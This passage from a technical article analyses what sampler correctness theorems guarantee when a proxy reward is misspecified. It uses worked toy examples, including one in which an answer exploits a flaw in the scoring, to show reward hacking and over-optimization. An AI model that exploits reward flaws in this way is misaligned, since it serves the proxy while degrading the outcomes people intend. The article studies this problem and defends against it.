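# What sampler correctness guarantees certify when the reward is misspecified

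## The target distribution, the sampler and the intended behavior

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, a sampler correctness guarantee is a theorem about an algorithm that generates text. It bounds how far the distribution of the algorithm's outputs can be from a target distribution that designers specified in advance. The target assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Designers usually build it from a language model and a numerical score that should be high for good responses, then use the algorithm to produce responses with those probabilities. A theorem can prove that the algorithm does this correctly without showing that the score is actually high for good responses.

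The *base model*, p, is the language model before any scoring, and it gives each response y a probability p(y). The *true reward*, h(y), is the score a response would get if someone could measure intentions perfectly. Usually nobody observes it, and it is an idealization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that raters often disagree with one another and with the researchers who hired them, which makes it awkward to speak of a single ground truth. Designers instead use a *proxy reward*, r(y), such as a model trained to predict human ratings, an AI judge or a hand-written formula. In a traffic control example from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a designer who wants short commutes might reward average vehicle speed. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between r and h that changes which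 responses are favored.

### From a reward to a target

The model with the highest expected proxy reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and consider it a defect even when the reward is perfect, because a model that repeats one sentence has lost its variety and can no longer express uncertainty.

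The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

measures how far a distribution q has moved from p. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Designers then look for the q that maximizes

E_q[r] − (1/β) · KL(q‖p),

where E_q[r] is the average proxy reward under q, and β, the *tilt strength*, sets how much reward counts against divergence. Many papers, Korbak and colleagues' among them, write the penalty as β · KL, so a large β in their notation means a weak tilt.

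The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Multiplying the objective by β and collecting both terms into one sum gives

β · E_q[r] − KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( p(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / q(y) ).

The numerator p(y) · exp(β·r(y)) is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let

π(y) = p(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z.

Substituting Z · π(y) for the numerator turns the right-hand side into

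log Z − KL(q‖π).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second, with its minus sign, is never positive. The maximum is therefore log Z, reached only when q = π. This π is called the *tilted distribution*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives it from the nonnegativity of KL alone, without calculus, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a three-line version of the same proof.

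Because the identity holds for every q, any distribution q other than π falls short of the best achievable value by exactly KL(q‖π)/β. Training a model on the penalized objective and sampling from π therefore have the same target distribution. Theorems about the tilted distribution are thus relevant both to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model against a learned reward, and to methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

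The same formula appears outside language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman traces it through control theory and reinforcement learning, concluding that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, point to still older versions in the information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. They also note that the target is the base model at β = 0 and that, as β grows without limit, the target keeps only the highest-scoring responses among those to which the base model gives nonzero probability.

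### Two answers

In a simple example, a model can give only two answers, one good and one bad. The base model gives the bad answer 3% of the time. The proxy reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order, scoring the bad one 1 and the good one 0, while the true reward scores the bad one −1 and the good one 0.

When only two scores are possible, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states that the odds under the target equal the odds under the base model times exp(β × the reward gap). The base odds of a bad answer are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. At β = 4, tilting by the proxy reward multiplies these odds by e⁴, about 54.6, which gives odds of 1.69, or a probability of 62.8%. Tilting by the true reward instead divides the base odds by 54.6.

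| Tilt strength β | Bad answers, exact sampling with the proxy reward | Bad answers, exact sampling with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 62.8% | 0.06% |

Every entry assumes a perfect algorithm. Under the proxy reward, bad answers become the majority once β passes about 3.48, the natural logarithm of the base model's 97-to-3 odds in favor of the good answer.

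One may object that this proxy, the exact negative of the true reward, is an unfair example. Laidlaw and colleagues consider such a reward and say that it was arguably never a proxy. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base model's behavior, and they call it *reward hacking* when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition and assumes that the learner cannot see the true reward.

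Adding a third answer is enough to meet that standard. Suppose the base model gives a dull answer 50% of the time, a good one 47% of the time and one that exploits a flaw in the scoring 3% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. On the base model's own output the two rewards correlate at about 0.57, so a designer who checked a sample would have some reason to be satisfied with the proxy. Exact sampling at β = 1 raises the average true reward from 0.44 to 0.53. The average then falls to 0.33 at β = 2 and −0.55 at β = 4, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. This pattern, in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls, is called *over-optimization*. The two-answer case leaves out the early improvement, so it makes most real proxies look worse than they are, but the same arithmetic drives down the true reward at larger β in both cases.

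### Why the target is hard to sample

A *sampler* is an algorithm that produces responses meant to follow a given target distribution. When there are only two possible answers, a sampler can be written in one line of code. For real text, Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments from which models build text, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by restricting a model to the letters A to E on multiple-choice questions, so that the sum has at most five terms. For open-ended text, Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, call both computing Z and sampling exactly from the target intractable.

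Z is the average of exp(β·r(y)) over the base model's output, so it can be estimated from samples, but the average can depend heavily on responses that rarely appear. In the two-answer case at β = 4, Z is 2.61, and the 3% of answers that are bad contribute 1.64 of it. A sample of twenty answers from the base model will contain no bad ones more than half the time, giving an estimate of 1 for Z. This is partly a matter of *coverage*, the amount of probability that the base model gives to the responses a better policy would produce. When coverage is poor, the responses that contribute most to Z are the least likely to be sampled. If p(y) is zero, the response still has zero probability after tilting.

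Language models also generate one token at a time, whereas the reward usually applies to the finished response. To follow the target exactly, a sampler would have to weight each candidate token by the exponentiated rewards of all the responses it could lead to. Because that weight is unknown, the sampler instead uses a *value function*, which estimates the reward that completions of a partly written response will earn.

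Z cancels when one compares two responses. As Faria and Smith observe, the ratio π(y)/π(y′) depends only on the two base probabilities and the difference in reward, so an algorithm that moves from response to response by accepting or rejecting changes never needs Z. Such algorithms approach the target as they run longer, and the theorems are about how fast they converge.

A *sampler guarantee* bounds the gap between the sampler's output distribution and the target distribution. A common measure of this gap is *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. If the distance is 0.01, the probability of any event, such as "the answer is bad", differs by at most one percentage point. For the two-answer target at β = 4, a guarantee of 0.01 puts the rate of bad answers between 61.8% and 63.8%, so a sampler that meets this tight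 guarantee cannot behave safely.

For systems that use tools, it may be impossible for any sampler to match the target distribution. Zhang gives an example in which the model has only one action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. The tilted distribution over whole episodes gives success a probability above one half (73% at β = 1), but the model cannot influence the coin. The tilt has changed the environment's probabilities as well as the model's. A guarantee for such an agent needs a target restricted to what the agent controls.

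### Choosing a target and sampling from it

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(β·r(y)) as the evidence. Faria and Smith specify that this is meant to be evidence that a person would prefer the response.

On this reading, building an aligned model involves two tasks that statisticians already keep separate: modeling, which means writing down a distribution that describes the desired behavior, and inference, which means sampling from that distribution, either by training a new model to approximate it or by changing how the old one generates text. The target distribution does not have to include the exponentiated score in the standard formula. If a dialogue system must never curse, for instance, Korbak and colleagues would give zero probability to every response that contains a curse and keep the relative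 probabilities of all the others. The choice of target does not depend on how the designers later approximate it, so a failure can occur because the target does not describe what people want or because the algorithm does not approximate the target well.

The Bayesian vocabulary can mislead, because "posterior" sounds like the conclusion a careful reasoner would reach, but a posterior is only as good as its evidence. In the two-answer case at β = 4, the prior favors the good answer by 32 to 1 and the proxy supplies evidence of 54.6 to 1 for the bad one, so a correct update favors the bad answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a reward model is always a proxy for the underlying preferences.

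When Korbak presented the argument online, a reader asked whether it implied that most effort should go into guarantees about the target distribution and less into guarantees about inference. Korbak was unsure about the right split but thought modeling was the more neglected side. He said that people rarely treat the target as an object they can write down and analyze. He added that designing good targets is a problem specific to alignment, whereas better inference algorithms are a general research problem and will see progress anyway.

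Others in the discussion doubted that the tilted distribution should be the target. One commenter considered staying close to the base model something of a hack, useful for keeping a model from changing faster than its reward model can be updated. They preferred to describe what people care about more accurately and optimize that. Another replied that we may never get good feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying near existing human text would then be an important protection against bad feedback. Korbak leaned toward this second view, saying that a good Bayesian should not trust the reward model blindly.

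The two-answer case gives some support to both camps. At β = 1 the base model limits bad answers to 7.8%, even though the reward is completely wrong, but by β = 4 this protection is gone. Korbak's instinct on the original question seems right for a further reason. Inference error usually shrinks with more computation, but an error in the target does not, so more computation only brings the output closer to the wrong target.

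### Three questions

The two failures that Korbak and colleagues describe don't cover every case, because a target can miss what people want for more than one reason. It helps to ask separately whether the output follows the target distribution, whether the target reflects the proxy reward, and whether the proxy reward reflects what people intend.

Sampler guarantees concern how well the output matches the target. In formal verification terms, the target is the *specification*, the formal statement that a proof shows a system to satisfy. The proof takes r as given, and replacing r with −r would leave it unchanged, apart from any effect on how hard the target is to sample.

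The target distribution depends on the base model p and the tilt strength β as well as the proxy reward r, so it need not match what the proxy alone would favor. Even with a perfect reward, 1.1% of answers are bad at β = 1, because tilting makes bad answers less likely without eliminating them. GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses with equal reward keep their relative probabilities at every tilt strength. If the base model makes one correct solution ten times as likely as another with the same reward, the target does too. When rewards differ, the odds change exponentially with the difference. At β = 1000, which corresponds to a penalty coefficient they give as an example of weak regularization, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

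They conclude that the loss of diversity many researchers see after reinforcement learning results from optimizing this objective correctly, whichever algorithm is used. A better sampler for the same target would therefore reproduce that loss more exactly. Their remedy keeps the algorithm and raises the reward of good responses that the base model rarely gives, so that the new target spreads its probability evenly over the good ones.

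Whether the proxy matches intentions is an empirical question about people, data and measurement, and it can't be answered from p, r and β alone. In the backwards proxy, r is exactly −h, so running it at β = −4 gives the same 0.06% of bad answers as running the true reward at β = 4. Wang and colleagues allow negative tilt strengths for such cases, but a designer has to know that the sign is wrong. Wang and colleagues find the right weights by checking a small set of responses against a trusted reward, which amounts to observing a little of h.

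When the reward is misspecified, sampling the target more accurately can make the behavior worse. For the two-answer target at β = 4, consider a sampler that returns the base model's answers unchanged. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.628 − 0.03 = 0.598, a very poor result by the standards of any theorem. Yet it gives bad answers only 3% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a perfect sampler.

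Sampling error can be harmful, so using a bad sampler is not a form of caution. If the true reward replaces the proxy and the same broken sampler again returns the base model, the distance from its output to the target is only 0.029, but it gives about 53 times as many bad answers as the exact sampler would.

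## What the theorems about samplers prove

Theorems about samplers differ in strength. An exact result proves that the output distribution equals the target. A finite-sample result bounds the distance between the two for a stated amount of computation, such as 100 draws from the base model. An asymptotic result proves only that this distance goes to zero as computation grows without limit. The two-answer case with the backwards proxy at β = 4 is a convenient test for several of these theorems because its target is easy to compute. The base model gives 3% bad answers, and the target gives 62.8%.

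### Choosing among complete responses

Rejection sampling draws a response y from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(β·r(y))/M, where M is an upper bound on exp(β·r). If it rejects the response, it draws again. An accepted response has probability proportional to p(y)·exp(β·r(y)), so the output follows the tilted distribution exactly. The algorithm doesn't need to compute the normalizing constant Z, but it does need M. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that M = 1 is enough when the score only marks responses as allowed or forbidden. Other scores require an estimate of M.

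An accepted answer takes M/Z draws on average. In the two-answer case, M is e⁴ (about 54.6) and Z is 2.61, so the average is about 21 draws. With the true reward it is about one, because the base model already gives mostly good answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) expresses the required computation in terms of the largest ratio π(y)/p(y) over all responses. If the target doubles the probability of the favored token at each of 100 steps, this ratio reaches 2¹⁰⁰, which means about 10³⁰ draws. A real system would stop long before that, and the result is exact only for a system with no limit on draws.

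Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The number of draws is fixed in advance, but the method has no fixed target distribution, because raising n shifts its output toward higher scores. Faria and Smith show that under strong assumptions, including rewards that follow a mixture of normal distributions, it behaves roughly like a tilted distribution whose tilt strength β grows with √(2 log n).

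*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves a closer connection for long responses. It assumes that each token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text and that the reward is a sum over neighboring positions. If n grows as exp(δm) for a response of m tokens, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. This requires a very large n, about 485 million at δ = 0.1 and 200 tokens. The theorem also allows the divergence itself to grow like √m, in which case the two distributions could end up with almost nothing in common. For a single-step response with continuous rewards, the paper proves that best-of-n and the tilted distribution agree exactly only when the rewards follow one particular exponential curve.

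Soft best-of-n does have a fixed target. It also draws n responses, but then picks response i with probability proportional to exp(β·r(yᵢ)) instead of always taking the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a finite-sample bound:

KL(π‖πₙ) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n),

where πₙ is the output distribution and CV is the standard deviation of exp(β·r) under the base model divided by its mean. For small errors this is about CV²/n, hence the usual description of the error as "of order 1/n". The theorem assumes independent draws and a finite set of responses, and nothing about whether r is a good reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to sinh²(β/2)/n. That is 13.2/n at β = 4 and about 5,500/n at β = 10, so a strong tilt needs far more samples for the same accuracy.

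The paper also states a lower bound of order 1/√n on the total variation distance and concludes that the 1/n rate in KL cannot be improved in general. The two-answer case does not support this. Direct calculation gives a distance of 0.275 at n = 20 and 0.057 at n = 100, which is close to a 1/n decline and implies that the KL divergence falls nearly as fast as 1/n². The upper bound holds in this case but is loose.

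Wang and colleagues extend the upper bound to weighted combinations of several models and rewards. They prove this by treating the whole combination as a single new reward and applying the existing theorem. The proof holds for any weights, positive or negative.

In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) use a small model to draft candidates for a large one and correct the scores for the difference between the two models. They prove that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε once the number of candidates, n, passes an explicit threshold, provided the small model gives some probability to everything the large one might write. The threshold contains the factor exp(2β·R), where R is the largest reward. With β = 4, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 28,000 candidates, even when the two models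 are identical. The theorem does not cover the step of the full algorithm that discards low-scoring drafts and has the large model write new ones.

### Accepting and rejecting changes

A *Metropolis-Hastings* algorithm can also use the same n draws. In the simplest version, the first draw starts as the current response y, and each later draw y′ replaces the current response with probability min(1, exp(β·(r(y′) − r(y)))). Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that for every n the distribution of the final response is at least as close to the target as that of soft best-of-n. The result holds for total variation distance, KL divergence in both directions and a broad family of similar measures. They developed it for blending several models, but the proof extends directly to reward-tilted targets. On problems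 small enough to enumerate every response, 9 Metropolis-Hastings draws came closer to the target on average than 51 draws of soft best-of-n in three of their five settings.

For the two-answer case, the share of bad answers works out as follows. The target is 62.8%.

| Draws | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n | Metropolis-Hastings on whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
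| 100 | 95.2% | 57.1% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 62.3% | 62.8% |

Best-of-n passes the target rate at about 32 draws and moves further beyond it with more draws. The other two methods converge to the target. Because this target is bad, the sampler with the better theoretical guarantee gives more bad answers at both 20 and 100 draws.

Kurennoy and colleagues' comparison does not establish how close either method comes to the target. Another of their theorems shows that both can be far from it when responses are long. Under conditions that typically hold when small differences accumulate over many tokens, the error becomes small only once log n is about as large as the KL divergence of the target from the base model. If the divergence is 0.1 per token, a 200-token response again needs hundreds of millions of draws. The limit applies to every rule that returns one of n independent draws,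 even one that uses the exact probabilities under both distributions, because it cannot return a response that the base model did not generate.

QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, avoids starting from scratch each time. It repeats this step:

1. Pick a position in the current response y at random, with every position equally likely.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending, which gives y′.
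3. Accept y′ with probability min(1, exp(β·(r(y′) − r(y))) · |y|/|y′|), where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Otherwise keep y.

Suppose that β = 4 and that the current response has 120 tokens and a proxy reward of 0.6. QAlign cuts it after token 40, and the base model writes a new ending, giving a 150-token response with a reward of 0.5. The reward factor is exp(4 × (0.5 − 0.6)) = 0.670 and the length factor is 120/150 = 0.8, so the acceptance probability is 0.536. QAlign draws a random number between 0 and 1, accepts the new response if the number is below 0.536, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the new response had a reward of 0.7 instead, the product of the two factors would be 1.19 and QAlign would certainly accept it.

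The base model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The target gives more weight to endings that are likely under the base model, but the base model also proposes those endings more often, by the same factor. QAlign therefore does not need access to token probabilities and can run on a model available only through an online service.

The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, because a given cut has probability 1/120 in the old response and 1/150 in the new one. In the example, the exponentiated reward of the new response is 0.670 times that of the old, and a move back is always accepted. Under the target distribution, moves from old to new therefore happen at a rate proportional to 0.536/120 and moves back at a rate proportional to 0.670/150, which both equal 0.00447. When every pair of responses balances in this way, a response drawn from the target distribution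 still follows that distribution after another step.

### What convergence in the limit leaves open

To reach the target from an arbitrary start, the algorithm needs two conditions besides balance. It must be able to reach every response from every other (irreducibility), and it must not get locked into a fixed cycle (aperiodicity). *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes these conditions as mild for its own sampler of this type. QAlign can reach any response that the base model can write, because it can always cut at the beginning and rewrite everything. Faria and Smith then use a standard theorem on such chains to conclude that the distribution of the current response converges to the tilted distribution from any starting point.

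This result is asymptotic. For any accuracy, some number of steps achieves it, but the theorem does not give that number. A version of QAlign that attempted a change only once in a million steps on average, and otherwise repeated its current response, would balance in the same way, so the same theorem would apply. After 1,000 steps, the chance that this version had attempted even one change would be about 0.1%, so its output would still be almost exactly the base model's. Because the theorem holds for both versions, it cannot by itself bound the error of either one after 1,000 steps.

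A convergence rate would fill the gap. For Metropolis-Hastings on whole responses in the two-answer case, each extra draw multiplies the distance by 0.952, so it falls below 0.01 after 85 draws. But this rate depends on how often the base model gives the bad answer, and nobody has the equivalent figures for open-ended text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) warns that with a poor starting point or poorly chosen proposals, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially, especially for long token sequences. Its method therefore moves through a series of intermediate targets, so that each stage starts near its own target.

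The theorem does not cover another step in QAlign, which is choosing the final answer from the chain. For questions with a definite answer, Faria and Smith take a majority vote over the responses the chain visits, and for open-ended tasks they choose the response most similar to the others, rather than returning the last response. Because the chain converges to the tilted distribution, the majority vote converges to that distribution's most common answer. If the bad answer has 62.8% of the probability under that distribution, a vote over a long enough chain returns it almost every time.

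### Guidance for unfinished responses

All these methods waste computation on responses that went wrong early. A value function can steer generation sooner. For a tilted target, the exact value V(x) of a partial response x is the average of exp(β·r(y)) over the full responses y that the base model generates from x. Choosing each next token with probability proportional to p(token | x) · V(x + token) would sample from the target exactly, with computation that grows only linearly with length.

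A model trained to estimate V is often called a *process reward model* or process verifier. Small errors in this estimate can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes the letters a, b and c at random and the target forbids c. The estimate is correct except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The sampler then picks a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 after 100 letters and about 0.98 after 10,000. In another example, the estimate arrives one token late and is never off by more than a factor of two, yet the sampler just reproduces the base model.

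*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, the method of Zhao and colleagues, corrects such errors by extending K partial responses, called particles, in parallel, one token at a time. When the base model proposes the tokens, each particle gets a weight equal to its new estimated value divided by its old one. The algorithm then draws K particles with replacement in proportion to these weights, so it tends to copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights. At the last token, it replaces the estimate with exp(β·r(y)). When the weights along a whole response are multiplied, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only exp(β·r(y)). Bad estimates therefore waste particles but do not change the target distribution.

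Zhao and colleagues show that the weights give an unbiased estimate of Z however poor the value estimates are. Unbiasedness is a property of the average over many runs, and it does not make the returned response accurate. With K = 1, the estimate of Z is still unbiased, but the algorithm has only one candidate, so it returns an ordinary response from the base model.

Bounds on log Z also give a way to measure the error of a particular sampler at a particular budget. The sampler's runs give a lower bound, and a modified run gives an upper bound if one exact sample from the target is available. The difference between the two bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the target. This is more useful for a given system than a limit theorem, but the exact sample may be hard to get. One test of the method targeted undesirable outputs, which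 is useful for finding a model's weaknesses before release. The algorithm and its proofs were the same as for any other score.

A bound stated in advance comes from Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, who study particle filtering, the general family to which sequential Monte Carlo belongs. For responses of T tokens and N particles, the total variation distance is at most

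T · √( C·(1 + D) / N ).

C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token. D bounds the chi-square divergence between the correct intermediate targets and the ones that the estimated values imply. This divergence weights large ratios heavily. The estimate has to be good only on average, whereas earlier theory required it to be good for every possible beginning.

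The bound holds for finite samples, but it can be too loose to be informative. In one experiment by Golowich and colleagues, a small language model wrote 64 tokens with 32 particles. Even with a perfect value function and the smallest possible constants, C = 1 and D = 0, the bound is 11.3, while total variation distance can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 410,000 particles, even in this best case. In the experiments, sampling error did rise as the value estimates got worse, as predicted. Golowich and colleagues also prove that ordinary sequential Monte Carlo needs at least on the order of √T particles even with perfect values. They remove this weakness by accepting or rejecting each extension separately.

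In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) state their condition in terms of the *Bellman error*, the mismatch between the estimated value of a partial response and the average estimate one step later. If this error is at most of order 1/T at every step, and one step never changes the estimate by more than a fixed factor L, sequential Monte Carlo gets within total variation distance δ of the target distribution in time that grows as T²/δ. They prove that the running time can be exponential in T without sufficiently accurate guidance. They also show that following a single particle can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the values are perfect. Adding a Metropolis-Hastings correction removes this limitation, and the number of correction steps grows only with log(1/δ).

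### Backtracking

VGB, the algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, builds a single response by adding tokens and sometimes deleting the last one. The possible partial responses form a tree, with the empty response at the root and finished responses at the leaves. At each step, VGB stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it moves to a neighboring node, choosing each move with probability proportional to its weight. The weight for adding a token is that token's probability under the base model times the estimated value of the longer text. The weight for deleting the last token is the estimated value of the current text. If a partial response has a high estimated value but its continuations have low ones, the walk tends to go back and take a different branch.

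Under these rules, the link between any text x and the text one token shorter has a fixed weight, p(x) times the estimated value of x. In the long run, the walk spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response y has only one link, because nothing can follow it. If the algorithm uses the actual score for finished responses, the weight of that link is p(y) · exp(β·r(y)). The finished responses therefore have exactly the right relative probabilities, however wrong the estimated values are elsewhere in the tree.

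Errors inside the tree affect VGB's speed. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the correct value, VGB gets within total variation distance δ of its target distribution after a number of steps that grows as T²·(1 + ε)⁴·log(1/δ), up to smaller factors. This bound applies to runs that end on a finished response. Each run does so with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), so the algorithm may need repeated runs, which brings the total to about T³ steps. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk as soon as it reaches a finished response. This saves time, but they acknowledge that it can bias the output, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the program they tested.

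A uniform bound on value errors is hard for a trained model to meet. A different kind of guarantee holds for estimates that are accurate only on average over the target's responses. With probability at least 1 − δ over responses drawn from the target, the algorithm's probability of producing the response is at least the target's probability divided by 48T(1 + ε)²/δ. For T = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that divisor is 192,000. The algorithm therefore can't give zero probability to most of the target's responses, but its output distribution can still be very different from the target.

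### Learning during sampling

*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that samplers need many more queries when value estimates are correct only to within a constant factor, whatever algorithm they use. With perfect values, T queries are enough to produce a response of T tokens. With approximate values, no algorithm can guarantee a total variation distance of 0.1 with substantially fewer than T² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 tokens, the difference is roughly between a thousand queries and a million. The result answers a question that had been open in theoretical computer science since 2010, and it means that the best versions of backtracking and particle filtering are already close to the limit.

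The limit assumes that the sampler's only information about the target comes from queries. *Test-time training* updates a model while it works on a single problem, using feedback on its partial attempts. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi model this by assuming that the target is known in advance to belong to a finite list F of candidate distributions. A simplified version of their algorithm generates text by sampling from the average of all the candidates. If the value estimates imply a much higher probability for some beginning of the text than this average does, most candidates must assign it too low a probability. The algorithm removes those candidates, which at least halves the list, and continues with the average of the rest.

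For a fixed vocabulary and value error, the full version needs about T·√(log|F|) queries, up to smaller factors, to reach any chosen total variation distance. This is fewer than T² when the list is not too large. The theorem bounds the number of queries, not the running time, because the algorithm has to go through the whole list explicitly. It also does not analyze the neural-network updates that real test-time training uses.

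### Value-function error and reward error

Most of the theorems assume that the score of the finished response is correct and that only the estimated value of unfinished responses is imperfect. Several of these papers describe their subject as imperfect verifiers, imperfect process rewards or approximate reward models, which a reader could mistake for a claim that the sampler still works when the reward misjudges what people want.

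Errors in the value estimates and in the reward can partly cancel. Suppose that in the two-answer case 10% of the base model's answers open with a certain phrase and 30% of those are bad, while all other answers are good. The overall rate of bad answers is still 3%. At β = 4 the exact value of the opening phrase is 0.7 + 0.3 × 54.6 = 17.1, and the value of any other opening is 1. A sampler that uses these values token by token opens with the phrase 65.5% of the time and gives bad answers 62.8% of the time, as the target requires. If the value estimate for the phrase is too low by a factor of two, the same sampler opens with the phrase only 48.7% of the time, and the rate of bad answers drops to 46.7%. VGB would correct this error and bring the rate back to 62.8%. If the estimate were too high instead, the sampler would give more bad answers than the target requires, and the correction would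 reduce them. In both cases, the correction moves the output toward a target that the backwards proxy defines.

The papers state this assumption explicitly. Rohatgi and colleagues require the exact final score for their total variation bound and remark that convergence to the target is impossible without it. Golowich, Chen and colleagues set the value estimate equal to the reward at the last token, and Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi do the same for complete sequences. Zhu and Lu also fix the last value to the given score in their formal set-up, although they say in their introduction that learned reward models inevitably deviate from the true task objective. Some of these papers write the score as r*, a symbol that other authors use for the true reward, but here it means whatever score defines the target.

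| Method | Type of guarantee | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact, with unlimited draws | Nothing |
| Soft best-of-n | Finite-sample, in KL | Nothing |
| QAlign | Asymptotic, with no rate | Nothing |
| Particle filtering | Finite-sample, in total variation | Values of unfinished responses, on average |
| Backtracking (VGB) | Finite-sample, in total variation | Values of unfinished responses, by a constant factor |
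| Sampling from a known list of candidates | Finite-sample, in total variation | Values of unfinished responses, by a constant factor |

Rohatgi and colleagues' average-case theorem is a partial exception because it also allows errors in the final score, so the true reward can define the target while the proxy supplies the estimates. In the two-answer case at β = 4, even the backwards proxy meets the theorem's condition, with 1 + ε about 2.7, because the condition averages over the correct target, where bad answers are very rare. The conclusion is correspondingly weak, since it ensures that good answers keep a reasonable share of the probability (they keep 37.2% here) but doesn't limit the share of bad answers.

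Geuter and colleagues also distinguish the proxy from a "golden" reward that represents the true one. They prove that as n grows, the average golden reward of their algorithm's output approaches that of the tilted distribution, with an error of order 1/√n. But that distribution is still defined using the proxy. In the two-answer case at β = 4, if a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the average golden reward converges to 0.372, compared with 0.97 for the base model.

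## How reward errors pass through a perfect sampler

Suppose a designer runs one of these samplers until its output matches the target almost perfectly. Whatever still separates the output from what people want must then come from the target. To measure that gap, let π_r be the base model tilted by the proxy reward, and let π_h be the base model tilted by the true reward at the same β. A designer who could observe h would sample from π_h. The real sampler aims at π_r and produces some distribution q. Its shortfall in average true reward splits into two parts:

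E_{π_h}[h] − E_q[h] = (E_{π_h}[h] − E_{π_r}[h]) + (E_{π_r}[h] − E_q[h]).

The first bracket, the *misspecification term*, does not contain q, so no sampler can reduce it. The second bracket is the *sampling term*. Moving a share δ of the probability between responses changes the average true reward by at most R·δ, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward. The sampling term is therefore at most R times the total variation distance between q and π_r in absolute value.

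In the two-answer case, R is 1. At β = 4, a sampler guarantee of 0.01 keeps the sampling term between −0.01 and 0.01, but the misspecification term is 0.627, so the total shortfall is between 0.617 and 0.637. The broken sampler that returned the base model's answers unchanged has a sampling term of −0.598, which cancels most of the misspecification term and leaves a shortfall of only 0.029.

The three-answer case, with its dull, good and exploiting answers, shows how the misspecification term grows when the proxy starts out useful.

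| β | Average true reward under π_h | Average true reward under π_r | Misspecification term | Correlation of r and h under π_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.528 | 0.180 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.327 | 0.545 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.981 | −0.552 | 1.533 | −0.97 |

At β = 1, tilting by the proxy still improves on the base model, but tilting by the true reward at the same strength would improve on it more, so the misspecification term is already positive.

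The last column explains the decline. As a distribution is tilted more strongly, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score that drives the tilt. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies this standard identity to a distribution over situations, but the algebra is the same for responses. The average true reward therefore rises only while r and h are positively correlated on the tilted output. Here the correlation reaches zero at β ≈ 0.88. A designer who measures a correlation of 0.57 on the base model's output can tell that the true reward will rise at first, but not how long it will keep rising.

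### A limit on the error of every response

Some reward errors are harmless. Let d(y) = r(y) − h(y) be the error on response y, and suppose that d varies by at most s between any two responses. A constant error has s = 0 and makes no difference, because it cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. In general, dividing one tilted distribution by the other gives

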